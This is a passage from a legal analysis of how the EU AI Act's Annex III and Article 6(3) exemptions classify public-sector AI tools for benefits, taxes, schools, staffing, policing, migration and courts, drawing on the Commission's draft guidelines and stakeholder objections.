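The same element separates the sickness-claim flag from the routing tool, although both send a file to someone else. The routing tool only proposes who should assess the claim. The flag rests on a judgement about the claim itself, and the claimant may face further scrutiny, a delay or a refusal as a result. In another of the Commission's examples, a tool assesses applications for healthcare to determine whether an external body should examine them in depth, and a case handler decides whether to forward them. The Commission considers this tool high-risk because its preliminary assessment is a decisive step, even though its output formally only indicates who should look at the file next. An office can therefore check its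 own "routing" tool by looking at what the tool bases its proposals on. Sorting by type of benefit and postcode is routing, but a tool that sends files to a fraud investigation team because something about them looks suspicious is a flag.

The Act treats banks more leniently than benefit agencies when they use software to detect fraud. Point 5(b) expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and the Commission's typical example is a tool that spots forged identity documents or bank statements. Point 5(a) contains no such exclusion. The same software could therefore fall outside the high-risk class when a lender runs it on loan applications but inside it when a benefit agency uses it to select claims for investigation. Claimants' dependence on the agency arguably justifies the difference, but vendors that sell to both markets may not expect it.

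Some agencies score claimants instead of flagging single claims. The Commission gives the example of a score for applicants for social housing or unemployment benefits that uses demographic, behavioural and financial data to predict fraud or long-term dependency. Such a score is high-risk unless it already amounts to prohibited social scoring. If an agency builds the score with logistic regression, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) has a further argument that the Act covers it. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* cites paragraph 45 of the Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI, which distinguishes optimising the way a system functions from adjusting its decision-making model. Only optimisation is outside the Act. On this argument, the Act covers a regression that learns from past cases which claimants to approve, because it shapes the decision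 itself.

The housing tool and the tool for company claims differ in several ways, but the Commission relies on one difference, whether the claimant is a natural person. Suppose employers keep paying their sick employees and recover part of the cost from a public fund. A tool that checks the employers' claims is outside point 5(a) if all the employers are companies, while a tool that checks a worker's own claim for sickness benefit is inside it. If the fund also accepts claims from a self-employed baker with two employees, the provider can no longer rely on this difference, because the baker is a natural person. The provider would have to argue that reimbursing an employer is not essential assistance. That argument seems plausible, but the draft does not address it.

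As with the routing tool, an official makes the assessment, but the legal chatbot supplies part of the reasoning. A case handler might ask it whether an applicant's brother, who lives in the annexe, belongs to her household. If the answer determines whether his income counts, it may decide the claim. The Commission stresses that the chatbot's answers are personalised to the individual case. It does not classify a chatbot that only explains what "household" means in the statute. There is a stronger argument that such a chatbot is not high-risk, at least if its instructions and design keep case handlers from typing in the facts of a claim.

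Some tools with a use listed in point 5(a), such as those that translate applications, still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3). But according to McCann FitzGerald, many systems that evaluate eligibility for public benefits will involve profiling, which rules out the exemption.

### Offers that nobody applied for

Point 5(a) can cover a system even when nobody has applied for a benefit or service. The European Commission considers a system high-risk if it suggests personalised invitations to preventive screening, such as mammograms, and checks whether the recipients are eligible. It does not consider a system high-risk if the system only identifies people who need preventive care, as long as nobody uses the output to prioritise or exclude people or otherwise influence access.

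However, need and eligibility can rest on the same facts. Suppose a health service offers mammograms to all women aged 50 to 69 and to younger women at high risk. A model that estimates the younger women's risk identifies both who needs the examination and who qualifies for it. A more practical test is whether a woman whom the model overlooks can still get the examination on the same terms. If the letter is only a reminder and her doctor can refer her without it, she misses only the reminder. If the clinic admits only women with an invitation, the model controls access and the provider can't rely on the Commission's exclusion. The provider should therefore state in its instructions that an office must not use the invitations to limit access.

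The same problem arises when an agency searches its records for households that qualify for a heating allowance and pays them without waiting for an application. The tool is used to grant a benefit, so it is high-risk even though the recipients will welcome the money. If the agency only invites these households to apply, the screening example suggests that the tool is still high-risk, because it checked the conditions before selecting whom to invite. Writing to every household would involve no such check. The difference is awkward, because an agency that does more to find people missing out on support also takes on more duties. One argument for those duties is that a household that receives no letter may conclude that it does not qualify.

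### Ranking people who already qualify

The social housing tool both checks eligibility and ranks applicants, so it falls within point 5(a) on any reading. The European Commission gives another example, a system that local authorities use to distribute a limited number of home-care hours among people who are already eligible. The Commission classes it as high-risk because it materially influences access to essential care, but this classification is harder to derive from the text.

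A vendor could object that point 5(a) does not mention priority, whereas point 5(d), on emergency calls, covers systems used "to establish priority" in sending out first responders. The legislature evidently knew how to include priority-setting when it wanted to. The vendor could also object that the Commission relies on material influence to show that the use is listed, when material influence belongs to the rules on exemptions, which matter only once a tool has a listed use.

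The home-care example still holds despite this objection, though for a different reason from the one the Commission gives. Eligibility includes the level of a benefit, and six and ten hours of care a week are different levels. Ranking applicants for a scarce good is similar. If 100 people qualify for 20 flats and the city follows the tool's ranking, the ranking in effect determines who receives a flat.

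The classification is less clear when a tool only sets the order in which claims are processed and everyone who qualifies eventually receives the full amount. In its example about limited processing capacity, the Commission mentions the timing of payments, but the tool in that example also assesses eligibility. Another tool might only predict how long each income support claim will take, so that the office can finish the quick ones first. An eligible claimant with a complicated work history might then wait two months with nothing to live on. The Commission includes being given lower priority among the harms that point 5(a) should prevent, but this tool neither evaluates eligibility nor grants anything, so the wording of the entry hardly covers it. A provider could rely on that wording to defend classifying the tool outside the high-risk list, although the Commission's examples tend to support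 the opposite conclusion. The defence fails if the tool orders claims by how likely they are to be valid, because estimating that likelihood is an evaluation of eligibility.

### Tax remission and tax credits

In paragraph 289, the European Commission excludes public support measures that are not benefits or services "as such". Its only example is tax remission, in which the state gives up tax that a person owes. The Commission accepts that remission may help people financially but does not consider this enough to make it a benefit or service.

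CDT Europe objects that this part of the draft is too narrow. According to CADE's summary of the submission, CDT Europe wants systems that administer tax credits to count as essential public assistance where they affect access to social support. Paragraph 289 does not mention tax credits, so the dispute is partly about what the exclusion covers.

A numerical example supports the objection. Suppose a state wants to give low-income families €1,200 a year. It could pay them a family benefit, remit up to €1,200 of their tax, or grant a refundable tax credit, which reduces the tax due and pays out whatever is left over. A family that owes €300 in tax would gain €1,200 from the benefit but only €300 from the remission. With the refundable credit, it would pay no tax and receive €900 in cash, again gaining €1,200. If an AI tool wrongly found the family ineligible, it would lose €1,200 under either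 the benefit or the credit, but if the exclusion extends to tax credits, only the tool for the benefit is high-risk.

The best reply is based on the wording of Annex III, which refers to assistance benefits and services. The legislature could have written "financial support" if it had meant to include every measure that leaves people with more money. A deduction for commuting costs also does this, and if it counted as essential assistance, much of the software for ordinary income tax assessment would become high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's interpretation of recital 58 supports this narrower reading, since the recital's broad language cannot add a use to the list. If tools for tax credits turn out to cause comparable harm, the Commission can amend Annex III by delegated act under the Act's conditions, which is more legitimate than broadening the entry through non-binding guidelines.

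This reply is convincing for remission and ordinary deductions. It is much weaker for an income-tested refundable credit, because the state pays that money to people with low incomes, and such a payment is normally called a benefit. Point 5(a) covers public authorities of every kind, including tax offices. The Dutch tax administration, for example, paid the allowances involved in the childcare benefits affair, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) cites as a documented case of concern affecting low-income families. The Commission could meet CDT Europe's objection without deleting paragraph 289 by limiting the exclusion to relief that only lowers a tax bill.

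The Commission may not want to widen the entry, because business groups think the draft guidelines already risk making too many systems high-risk (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*). If paragraph 289 stays as it is, an office that runs a refundable credit could probably rely on it before its market surveillance authority, since these authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Court of Justice could still decide otherwise. An office that pays out money because people are poor, ill or raising children would be safer to treat the scheme's eligibility tool as high-risk, whatever the scheme is called.

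## Other public-sector work: permits, taxes, schools, staff, policing, migration and courts

Most offices do not pay benefits, so they have to check their tools against the rest of Annex III. Here too, only the listed uses count, not the whole area of work. The European Commission calls these uses a limited set and expects most AI systems in the eight areas to fall outside it. Annex III has no heading for building permits or taxes, so a tool for either is on the list only if it also does something listed under another heading.

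### Permits, subsidies, procurement and paperwork

The table applies the wording of Annex III to common office tasks, with the Commission's examples as a guide where they exist.

| Work | A tool outside the list | What would bring it inside |
|---|---|---|
| Building permits | Compares drawings with the zoning plan and recommends approval or refusal | It also assesses whether a disabled homeowner qualifies for social assistance to adapt the house (point 5(a)) |
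| Business permits | Estimates the chance that an application for café tables contains false information | The provider also offers it for assessing residence permits (point 7(c)) |
| Company subsidies | Scores companies' applications for innovation grants | It also assesses self-employed people's claims for income support (point 5(a)) |
| Procurement | Compares bids on price and delivery time | It rates the freelancer who submitted the bid (point 4) |
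| Planning | Forecasts pupil numbers for a district | It assigns individual children to schools (point 3(a)) |
| Internal search and drafting | Finds building rules and drafts letters | It applies the law to the facts of an individual asylum or benefit claim (points 7(c) and 5(a)) |
| Records management | Sorts and archives building files | It assesses the evidence in an asylum file (point 7(c)) |

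AI systems that help decide who gets a licence needed for work are harder to classify. The heading of point 4 includes "access to self-employment", and the European Commission applies it to self-employed people wherever AI systems "mediate or condition their access to work opportunities". A taxi driver without a licence has no such access. But the uses listed under the heading concern recruiting or selecting people and managing them at work, and the Commission's explanation of "selection" refers to self-employed people and their contracting parties. A licensing authority does not hire the driver. A tool that assesses taxi licence applications is therefore probably outside point 4, but its provider should record the reasons, because the Commission's phrase about access to work opportunities supports the opposite view.

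Procurement raises a similar problem when the bidders are individuals. In a footnote, the European Commission explains that a tool for evaluating tenders is not high-risk just because a sole trader might submit one, as long as the tool assesses the proposal and does not in effect select or exclude the person. If a city invites bids for sign-language interpreting, a tool that compares prices and available hours meets this condition, but one that scores each interpreter's qualifications and past ratings is assessing the person. A freelancer's proposal often consists largely of their experience, so a buyer who wants to keep the tool off the high-risk list may have to leave that part to a human evaluator.

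The same record-handling function can be classified differently depending on the office that uses it. Suppose a tool sorts the documents in a file and puts those it rates as unimportant at the bottom. This involves no listed use in a building department, but the European Commission would treat it as high-risk in an asylum office, because a tool that uses the substance of a live case to prioritise evidence materially influences the examination.

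### Schools and student grants

Point 3 covers systems used to admit people or assign them to schools or courses, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education suits a person, or detect cheating during tests. A system that a municipality uses to assign children to public schools by address, catchment area, capacity and siblings is high-risk. A university chatbot that explains admission requirements to prospective students is not high-risk, as long as it gives no personalised recommendations that could influence admission.

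Offices that award scholarships also need to check point 3(a), even if they have concluded that the scholarship is not an "essential" benefit under point 5(a). According to the European Commission, point 3(a) covers a tool that determines eligibility from an applicant's income, expenses and family size, because the money can determine whether the applicant has access to an institution.

For the evaluation of learning outcomes, the Commission's draft treats only summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, as high-risk. It excludes formative assessment, which gives pupils feedback while they learn. A learning assistant that gives feedback throughout the year is still high-risk if teachers also use its reports for the final grade. CADE reports that CDT Europe wants formative assessment included because it can significantly influence what pupils learn. The text of point 3(b)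 gives this objection some support, since it expressly includes evaluations used to steer the learning process, which is the purpose of formative assessment. The Commission's narrower reading keeps ordinary exercise software out of the high-risk class, but it needs a better explanation of the words about steering the learning process.

The entry on cheating, point 3(d), is also narrow. Software that watches students during an online exam is high-risk. A program that checks essays or homework for plagiarism falls outside the entry because the students wrote the work unsupervised and had already submitted it, though such a program can still wrongly accuse a student.

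### Recruiting and managing staff

Point 4 applies to public employers as it does to companies. The European Commission's high-risk examples include a system that assigns teachers or doctors to posts after they pass a competitive examination. It uses their test scores, seniority and preferences, and the administration relies on the resulting list. A tool that allocates desks in a shared office is outside point 4 because it does not distribute work, evaluate anyone or affect employment rights.

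Point 4(b) can also cover tools that an office bought for casework. A benefit agency's routing tool that only proposes who should assess a claim falls outside point 5(a). If it distributes files by availability and required professional qualification, it also falls outside point 4(b). But if it gives difficult files to the fastest or best-rated case handlers, it allocates tasks based on individual behaviour, which point 4(b) lists. The tool would then be high-risk because of its effect on staff, not applicants.

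A tool may warn a case handler who is about to send a decision to the wrong address. The Commission does not treat such a tool as high-risk if only the worker receives the warning and its design does not pressure staff to produce more. This exclusion would be hard to rely on if managers received a monthly report on who triggered the most warnings.

Public employment services use AI on jobseekers too. The Commission classes a system as high-risk if it ranks candidates for vacancies or suggests vacancies to jobseekers through an agency's caseworkers. Point 4(a) does not cover a similar tool that jobseekers run for themselves and whose results only they see.

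### Emergency calls

Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, or that decide or set priorities for sending out police, firefighters and medical aid. One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system is a tool that identifies apparently life-threatening calls in the queue and alerts the call-taker, who decides whether to answer them first. A tool that transcribes a caller's words and picks out relevant keywords is not covered because it does not evaluate or classify the call.

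Transcribing emergency calls is close to classifying them. The system in another of the high-risk examples also transcribes calls and detects keywords, but it uses them to help the call-taker judge how severe the emergency is. A vendor that adds a red warning to a transcript whenever someone says "not breathing" has arguably moved from transcription to classification.

### Policing, taxes and customs

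Point 6 lists five uses: assessing the risk that someone will become a victim of crime, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that someone will offend, and profiling people during criminal investigations. It applies to law enforcement authorities, those acting on their behalf and EU bodies that support them. It covers a police tool that estimates the danger facing a victim of domestic violence, but not one that predicts burglaries by neighbourhood without linking the prediction to identifiable people. A camera system that detects speeding is not covered either, even though a fine may follow.

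Recital 59 excludes from point 6 systems that providers specifically intend for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities, or for the administrative analysis of information by financial intelligence units under anti-money-laundering law. The European Commission looks at what an authority does, whatever its name. If a tax authority has both auditors and criminal investigators, a tool falls under point 6 only if the authority is to use it for law enforcement and that use is one of the five listed.

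A tax office might use a model to estimate how likely each return is to understate income. Auditors use the scores to decide which returns to check more closely, and a taxpayer who made a mistake receives a corrected bill. This is administrative work, so point 6 does not apply, even though the model evaluates individuals. If criminal investigators use the same scores to find tax fraud suspects, the system profiles people in the detection of criminal offences and falls under point 6(e).

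Penalties complicate this division. Suppose the auditors can add a 50% surcharge when someone deliberately understates income, and national law calls the surcharge administrative. The European Commission excludes administrative offences from point 6, but it describes the exempt compliance checks as "not punitive in nature" and notes that the national label does not settle whether an offence is criminal. Under the *Engel* criteria, which the European Court of Human Rights developed in 1976 and the Court of Justice later adopted, a court considers the label in national law, the nature of the offence and the severity of the possible penalty. Meeting one criterion can be enough, so a heavy surcharge meant to punish and deter can count as criminal whatever national law calls it.

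It seems more sensible to decide whether a tool falls under point 6 by looking at what it assesses than by asking whether it might lead to such a surcharge. If every tool that might lead to one were covered, much ordinary tax auditing would become law enforcement, and recital 59 would have little effect. A tool that selects returns with probable errors, before anyone alleges an offence, still supports an administrative check, while one that predicts which taxpayers lied on purpose is much closer to point 6. The draft does not draw this distinction, and tax authorities would benefit from an example in the final text.

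An audit can also uncover a crime by chance. The Commission writes that customs systems should be high-risk if authorities also use them to detect criminal offences and the use matches an entry in point 6. By the same reasoning, a single referral after a tax audit would hardly change a tool's purpose, but sending investigators the highest scores every week probably would. The office should check the classification before it gives investigators access.

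For customs, the European Commission's main example is a system that estimates whether goods break rules on matters such as food safety, product safety or intellectual property. Customs officers use it to decide what to inspect, and it falls outside point 6. The Commission also places outside point 6 systems that assess consignments but may process the importer's earlier irregularities, links to criminal organisations or record for drug trafficking. Its reasons are that these systems evaluate goods and rely on verifiable data. This example is less convincing, because when the importer is a sole trader, a score that depends on that person's criminal record is hard to describe as an evaluation of goods alone.

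### Asylum, visas and residence permits

Point 7 applies to authorities responsible for migration, asylum and border control, which can include a local office that examines residence permit applications. According to the European Commission, a tool that compares an applicant's statements with earlier submissions to find discrepancies relevant to credibility is high-risk. An assistant that answers applicants' common questions, books appointments and reports the status of an application falls outside point 7 because it does not help the authority examine anyone's eligibility.

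Under point 7(c), the Commission includes tools that detect copied signatures or manipulated photographs as a step in deciding on a visa, a residence permit or asylum. Point 7(d), on detecting and identifying people, excludes the verification of travel documents, so a vendor that has read only that exclusion could misclassify such a tool.

Complaints can also fall under point 7(c) if they relate to the eligibility decision. The point covers a tool that helps an authority examine a complaint about poor interpretation at an asylum interview, because the interpretation affects whether the procedure was fair, but not a tool that sorts complaints about queues at the counter.

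### Courts and administrative appeals

Point 8(a) covers systems that assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to a concrete set of facts. A tool that reads the facts of a case and suggests which precedents apply is high-risk. A tool that transcribes hearings falls outside point 8(a), even though the transcript becomes part of the file and an error in it could matter. The European Commission says its view of transcription tools could change if the system also summarised or selected the key arguments.

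Recital 61 excludes from the high-risk category AI systems for purely ancillary administrative activities that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Its examples include anonymising judgments and communication between staff, and the Commission adds tasks such as checking court fees and powers of attorney. Assigning cases to judges by specialisation, workload and holidays is also ancillary. The exclusion may no longer apply if the software also makes a legal assessment, such as whether the court has jurisdiction or whether a single judge or a panel should hear the case. Because the recital concerns the administration of justice, a benefit agency cannot rely on it for its own clerical tools and has to check the wording of point 5(a) and the Article 6(3) exemptions instead.

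Point 8 does not normally cover administrative appeal bodies. The European Commission excludes "quasi-adjudicative bodies" and gives data protection and competition authorities acting as administrative bodies as examples. Suppose a homeowner objects to the refusal of a building permit, and a municipal committee reviews the decision. Point 8 would not normally cover software that the committee uses to apply the planning rules to her case, because the committee is part of the administration. If the homeowner then goes to court and the judge uses the same software, it falls under point 8(a). The provider therefore has to know whether its customers include courts.

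Some appeal bodies are harder to classify because they function as independent tribunals even though they are not called that. The Commission refers to case law in which the Court of Justice considers whether a body is established by law, permanent and independent, has compulsory jurisdiction, hears both sides and applies rules of law. A specialised tax tribunal may meet these criteria, but an appeals board whose members the mayor can dismiss at will would probably not count as independent.

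Such a board could also come under point 8(a) because that point covers alternative dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The European Commission's examples of alternative dispute resolution include ombudsmen and complaints boards. An ombudsman who only makes recommendations falls outside point 8(a), but a complaints board whose decisions bind the city might fall within it even if it isn't a court. The Commission refers to civil "and other disputes" without explaining whether these include disputes between citizens and public authorities. An independent appeals board with binding powers should therefore not assume that it is outside point 8(a) just because it is a non-judicial body.

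Whether a tool for asylum or benefit appeals is on the list seldom depends on point 8. The Commission names administrative appeal bodies among the authorities that point 7 can cover, and a tool that reassesses someone's eligibility for an essential benefit also falls under point 5(a) on appeal. The status of the appeal body matters most for subjects such as permits and taxes, where the original decision was outside the list.

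### The dispute over a closed list

Decisions outside the list can do as much harm as those inside it. A taxi driver who loses a licence loses an income and may then apply for unemployment benefit. The tool that assesses eligibility for the benefit is high-risk, although the tool used in the licensing decision probably was not. The treatment of fraud detection is also hard to explain to the people concerned. An agency's model that flags a sickness benefit claim as suspicious is high-risk, but a tax office's model that flags the same person's return for an administrative audit normally isn't, even if the audit lasts months and the person has to pay an accountant. The legislature acknowledged in the AI Omnibus that bias in permit tools can restrict people's rights.

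Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) help to explain this result in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. They argue that the Act weighs possible harm against a system's legitimate purposes, and then weighs the benefit of regulation against the burden on providers, deployers and regulators, including the financial and organisational burden on public bodies. The legislature treats the risks of the remaining systems, including permit tools, as acceptable. They also note that neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its recent guidelines give a specific method for calculating risk, so critics who think the legislature drew the line in the wrong place have no calculation to examine.

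The main advantage of a closed list is legal certainty. A town with one lawyer can compare a tool with the entries in Annex III and often get a clear answer, although there are borderline cases. Under an open rule, such as one covering every system that may significantly affect a person's rights, each provider would have to estimate the probability and severity of harm from its own product. Gasiola and colleagues warn that letting providers and deployers decide how to measure risk invites "risk hacking", in which they choose or manipulate the measurement to avoid a high-risk classification. Under a closed list, providers still have this incentive and can describe a system's intended purpose selectively, but a market surveillance authority can check that description more easily than a risk score the provider devised itself.

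Proportionality also favours the closed list. Without it, a town that builds a tool to check applications for café tables would have to meet the same requirements as an agency that scores benefit claims, and might reasonably give up the tool and process the applications more slowly. This argument is strong for café tables but much weaker for taxi licences, which suggests that the legislature could have divided permits more finely and still kept a closed list.

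Defenders of the list can also point to Article 7, which lets the Commission add, modify or, under separate conditions, remove uses by delegated act, and to Article 112, which requires it to review the list every year. A new use must pose a risk at least equivalent to that of the systems already listed. The Commission has to consider, among other things, how far people depend on the outcome, how unequal the balance of power is and how easily someone can correct or reverse the result. A system that refuses permits for café tables would probably not meet this test, but one that revokes taxi licences might.

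But Article 7 also requires any new use to belong to one of the eight areas already in Annex III, which limits its value as an answer to the critics. Occupational licences could arguably fit under "access to self-employment", and refundable tax credits under essential public benefits. Building permits do not fit comfortably in any area, and neither do ordinary tax audits, which recital 59 separates from law enforcement. The Commission could propose a new area for these, but only the European Parliament and the Council could add it.

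## The four exemptions for limited tasks, and what cancels them

A tool with a use listed in Annex III can still be low-risk. Software that translates benefit applications, for example, helps officials evaluate eligibility, a use listed in point 5(a). Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt this software from the high-risk class because it does less than software that scores claimants. The provider must document and register the exemption, but the high-risk obligations in Chapter III then don't apply to the provider or the offices that use the tool.

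The text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page begins with a principle. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The principle applies where the system fulfils any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed.
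- It detects patterns in decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Systems that are high-risk under EU product law cannot use the exemption either. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

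The Commission regards the four conditions in Article 6(3) as exhaustive. Because the article does not contain the word "only", a provider might argue that they are examples and that any harmless system qualifies. Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog, reads the draft as offering no general exemption for systems that pose little risk. Article 6(6) supports the Commission's view. It lets the Commission add conditions by delegated act if there is concrete and reliable evidence of listed systems that pose no significant risk, a power the legislature would hardly have needed if providers could already rely on low risk alone. Under Article 6(7), the Commission must also delete a condition if the evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection.

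### Tasks before and during the assessment

A narrow procedural task changes how information is arranged without evaluating it. Recital 53 gives three examples: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and finding duplicates among a large number of applications. A school authority's tool passes the European Commission's test if it sorts admission applications by the grade listed on each form. A tool fails if it makes a value judgement about data relevant to the decision, for instance by labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" or by scoring them.

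The Commission's most detailed example concerns visa files. The tool may scan documents, convert them to text, put them in fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", and mark exact duplicates. It may not hide documents, rank them in a way that evaluates them, suggest next steps or comment on credibility. The limit to exact duplicates is important because an applicant's payslips for March and April may differ only in the date. If a tool marks one as a copy of the other, the official may overlook a month's income.

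The Commission also accepts a tool that flags incomplete forms so that the office can return them. A missing signature clearly fits this description. But a tool that flags a jobseeker's form because the list of job applications looks too short is assessing the evidence.

A similar distinction applies when public employers advertise posts. As Data Protection Report explains, a tool that writes a job description is exempt if a recruiter has already defined the tasks and qualifications, but not if the tool itself works out the necessary qualifications from a general description of the post, since those qualifications determine who can apply.

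The software industry association BSA, in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), wants the Commission to count sorting material as "useful" or "less useful" as procedural if a person has defined the criteria. Its example is a tool that classifies whether job applicants have the requisite experience, where a recruiter sets the criteria in advance and reviews the results. The argument works for a criterion such as holding a lorry driver's licence, which the tool can look up, but it is weaker for experience. Someone has to judge whether three years at a hotel reception count as experience of dealing with the public, and in BSA's example the tool makes that judgement before the recruiter reviews the result. The Commission already exempts CV parsers, which can extract the hotel job and its dates without judging them. BSA's tool would probably also fail to qualify for the exemption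 because it profiles the applicants.

A preparatory task takes place before the assessment, whereas a procedural task can also occur during it. Some tasks are both. Recital 53 lists indexing, searching, text and speech processing, linking data to other sources and translating initial documents as examples of preparatory tasks. The European Commission considers a task's role in the process and how close it comes to the final decision. Providing general information, such as references to the legal provisions and internal guidelines for a type of benefit, counts as preparatory, but making a specific recommendation or evaluating the case does not.

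Linking data can easily turn into evaluation. A tool that attaches a population register entry to an application prepares the assessment. If the tool also states that the applicant "does not meet the residence condition", it has carried out part of the assessment, even if the case handler would have reached the same conclusion.

### Tasks after an official has finished

The exemption for improving human work applies only if a person has completed an activity that produced a result and the system improves that result. The European Commission notes that the legislature chose the word "improve" over "review", and concludes that the system must not aim at a materially different result. Recital 53 mentions tools that improve the language of a document someone has already drafted. The Commission adds tools that flag errors or contradictions in finished work, link conclusions to the evidence in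 the file, or convert approved text into an accessible format. A tool that checks an official's decision and offers a substantially different solution does not qualify.

The Commission also says that an improvement should not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position, even through decisions that people take based on the output. This limit is hard to reconcile with the Commission's examples. For example, an official may have finished a decision granting €460 a month when the calculation in the file comes to €640. If a tool flags the contradiction and the official corrects the amount, the claimant receives €180 a month more, although this is the kind of quality assurance that the Commission exempts. The limit would make sense if it covered only changes that the tool itself makes or proposes, and the Commission should state this in the final guidelines.

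Even a language tool can exceed that narrower limit. If an official writes that the agency "will stop payment unless you reply by 1 March" and the tool shortens this to "please reply by 1 March", the letter is friendlier, but the claimant no longer learns that payment will stop if they miss the date.

The condition on decision patterns allows a larger role, in which the system may inform a human review that replaces the original assessment. The Commission sets three limits on this role. The official must have completed every step of the original assessment. The system may compare the result with earlier decisions, but may not derive criteria from them to propose a new assessment. The human review must be meaningful and consider the evidence behind the original assessment as well as the system's output. The system should therefore explain any discrepancy it flags.

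A benefit office that normally rejects 12% of students' claims for housing allowance might find that it rejected 30% in March. A tool passes if it lists the March rejections and reports that most of them counted the parents' income, which earlier decisions had left out. A reviewer can then open the files and find out whether the law changed or someone made a mistake. If the tool instead calculates that a particular student should have received €210, it has made a new assessment and fails. The Commission gives a similar example of a tool that passes, which analyses completed eligibility checks for quality assurance without proposing outcomes in live cases or evaluating staff.

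### What counts as material influence

Recital 53 defines material influence, which the Act's articles leave undefined. A system lacks material influence if it has no "impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making" (*Recital 53*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

Material influence seems best understood as the effect a tool has when it works as intended, leaving aside the damage it could do when it fails. A fraud score has such an effect because the office treats high and low scores differently, but a working scanner does not. Read literally, the term would also cover failures, and almost no tool would qualify for an exemption, since even a scanner that drops the second page of a bank statement can change the outcome of a claim. Yet the recital treats file handling and translation as tasks that qualify, although both can go wrong. The conditions in Article 6(3) also refer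 to what the provider intends the system to do.

It is less clear whether a provider has to assess material influence separately. In paragraph 88, the European Commission writes that a system meeting one of the conditions needs no separate assessment of whether it poses a significant risk, even though some risks may remain. But the same paragraph requires the provider to interpret the conditions in light of the principle that the system should not materially influence the outcome.

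These two statements are compatible if risk, meaning the probability and severity of harm, is distinct from influence on the decision. The provider of a translation tool has to assess how the translation influences the decision, because otherwise it cannot establish that the task is only preparatory. It does not have to estimate how many claimants might lose a benefit through a mistranslation, or how badly they would suffer.

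According to CADE, CDT Europe wants a stricter rule, under which a system that materially influences decisions would remain high-risk even if it appears to meet one of the conditions. For procedural and preparatory tasks, this would usually give the same result as the Commission's approach, since a task that shapes the substance of a decision is neither narrow nor preparatory. The two approaches differ on the exemption for detecting decision patterns. The report on the March rejections, for example, might lead the reviewer to overturn 30 decisions. The legislature accepted this considerable influence on condition that a person properly reviews the cases. Under CDT Europe's rule, this exemption would cover little.

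The recital's wording gives CDT Europe some support. Under the recital, an absence of material influence "could include" the four situations, which suggests that meeting a condition may not always be enough for the exemption. But under Article 6(3) the exemption "shall apply" where a system meets any of the conditions, and a recital cannot override an article.

Business groups mainly object that the concept is vague. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (2026) warns that, without clear criteria, companies will struggle to determine where one system ends and who is responsible for it. BSA asks for an objective threshold that excludes summaries, reference documents and any output that requires substantive human interpretation. A clearer threshold would help, but excluding every output that requires such interpretation would exempt far too much. A fraud score of 0.73 means little until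 an official interprets it, so BSA's threshold could exempt the scoring tools that the Commission considers clearly high-risk.

### Four exempt tools in a benefit office

The European Commission's examples for point 5(a) include four tools that have a listed use but qualify for an exemption. For each one, the Commission cites both the procedural and the preparatory condition.

| Tool | Why the task is limited | What the Commission expects of the case handler |
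|---|---|---|
| Translates applications for public assistance | Translation is unavoidable but does not decide eligibility | Nothing specific |
| Answers factual questions about an applicant, such as their age | It presents existing facts without evaluating them | To review the information, so that the decision does not rest solely on the output |
| Summarises medical reports | It only summarises what the reports contain | To review the relevant information in the reports before deciding |
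| Transcribes and summarises an interview with an applicant | The summary supports the decision but is not decisive | To be present at the interview and able to check the summary |

In three of the four examples, the exemption relies partly on a human check. This may conflict with the Commission's position elsewhere that human involvement counts only as evidence that a tool's task is limited. Whether it does depends on what the check contributes in each example.

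Translation is exempt because of the nature of the task, and recital 53 expressly mentions the translation of initial documents. The exemption does not depend on whether the case handler can check the output. A case handler who cannot read an application in Spanish cannot check the translation either. For example, the Spanish word *pensión* can mean a retirement pension or child maintenance, and a benefits law may treat the two kinds of income differently. The Commission's reason for the exemption, that translation is unavoidable, is weaker, because assessing the claim is also unavoidable and a tool that does so is high-risk.

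The factual chatbot differs from its high-risk counterpart in the kind of question it answers. An applicant's age is in the file, whereas answering a legal question requires applying the law to the facts. The human check doesn't distinguish the two, because a case handler takes the final decision with both. A question may look factual and still require a legal judgement. If a benefit requires five years of residence, a case handler might ask the chatbot how long the applicant has lived in the country. If the file shows three addresses and an eight-month gap, the answer depends on whether the gap counts, which is a legal judgement. To keep the exemption, the provider could have the chatbot list the addresses and dates and leave the total to the case handler.

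The human check matters much more for the interview summary. The Commission grants the exemption only if the case handler attends the conversation and can check the text. If a contractor's call centre conducts the interview and sends the case handler the summary, the reason for the exemption no longer applies, even though the software does the same work. The case handler's presence gives someone a chance to correct the summary but doesn't make it less selective. It is therefore a safeguard against the tool's errors, as human oversight is for high-risk systems under Article 14. CDT Europe's complaint about human oversight in the examples applies best to the summary tools.

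### Whether a summary can be neutral

Every summary leaves something out, and the omission can affect a decision even if the summary contains nothing false. For example, a rheumatologist might report that a woman can walk 200 metres on most days but cannot leave her bed on two days a week. If a tool summarises this as "can walk 200 metres" and she has applied for a care allowance that depends on how often she needs help, the omitted information may decide her claim.

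This is difficult to reconcile with the European Commission's test for procedural tasks. A tool that labels a document "less useful" fails that test, even though the official can still see the document and disagree with the label. A summary that omits a passage also treats it as less useful, but without showing the official what was left out. The Commission is also stricter about courts, where adding summaries to a transcription tool could change its classification.

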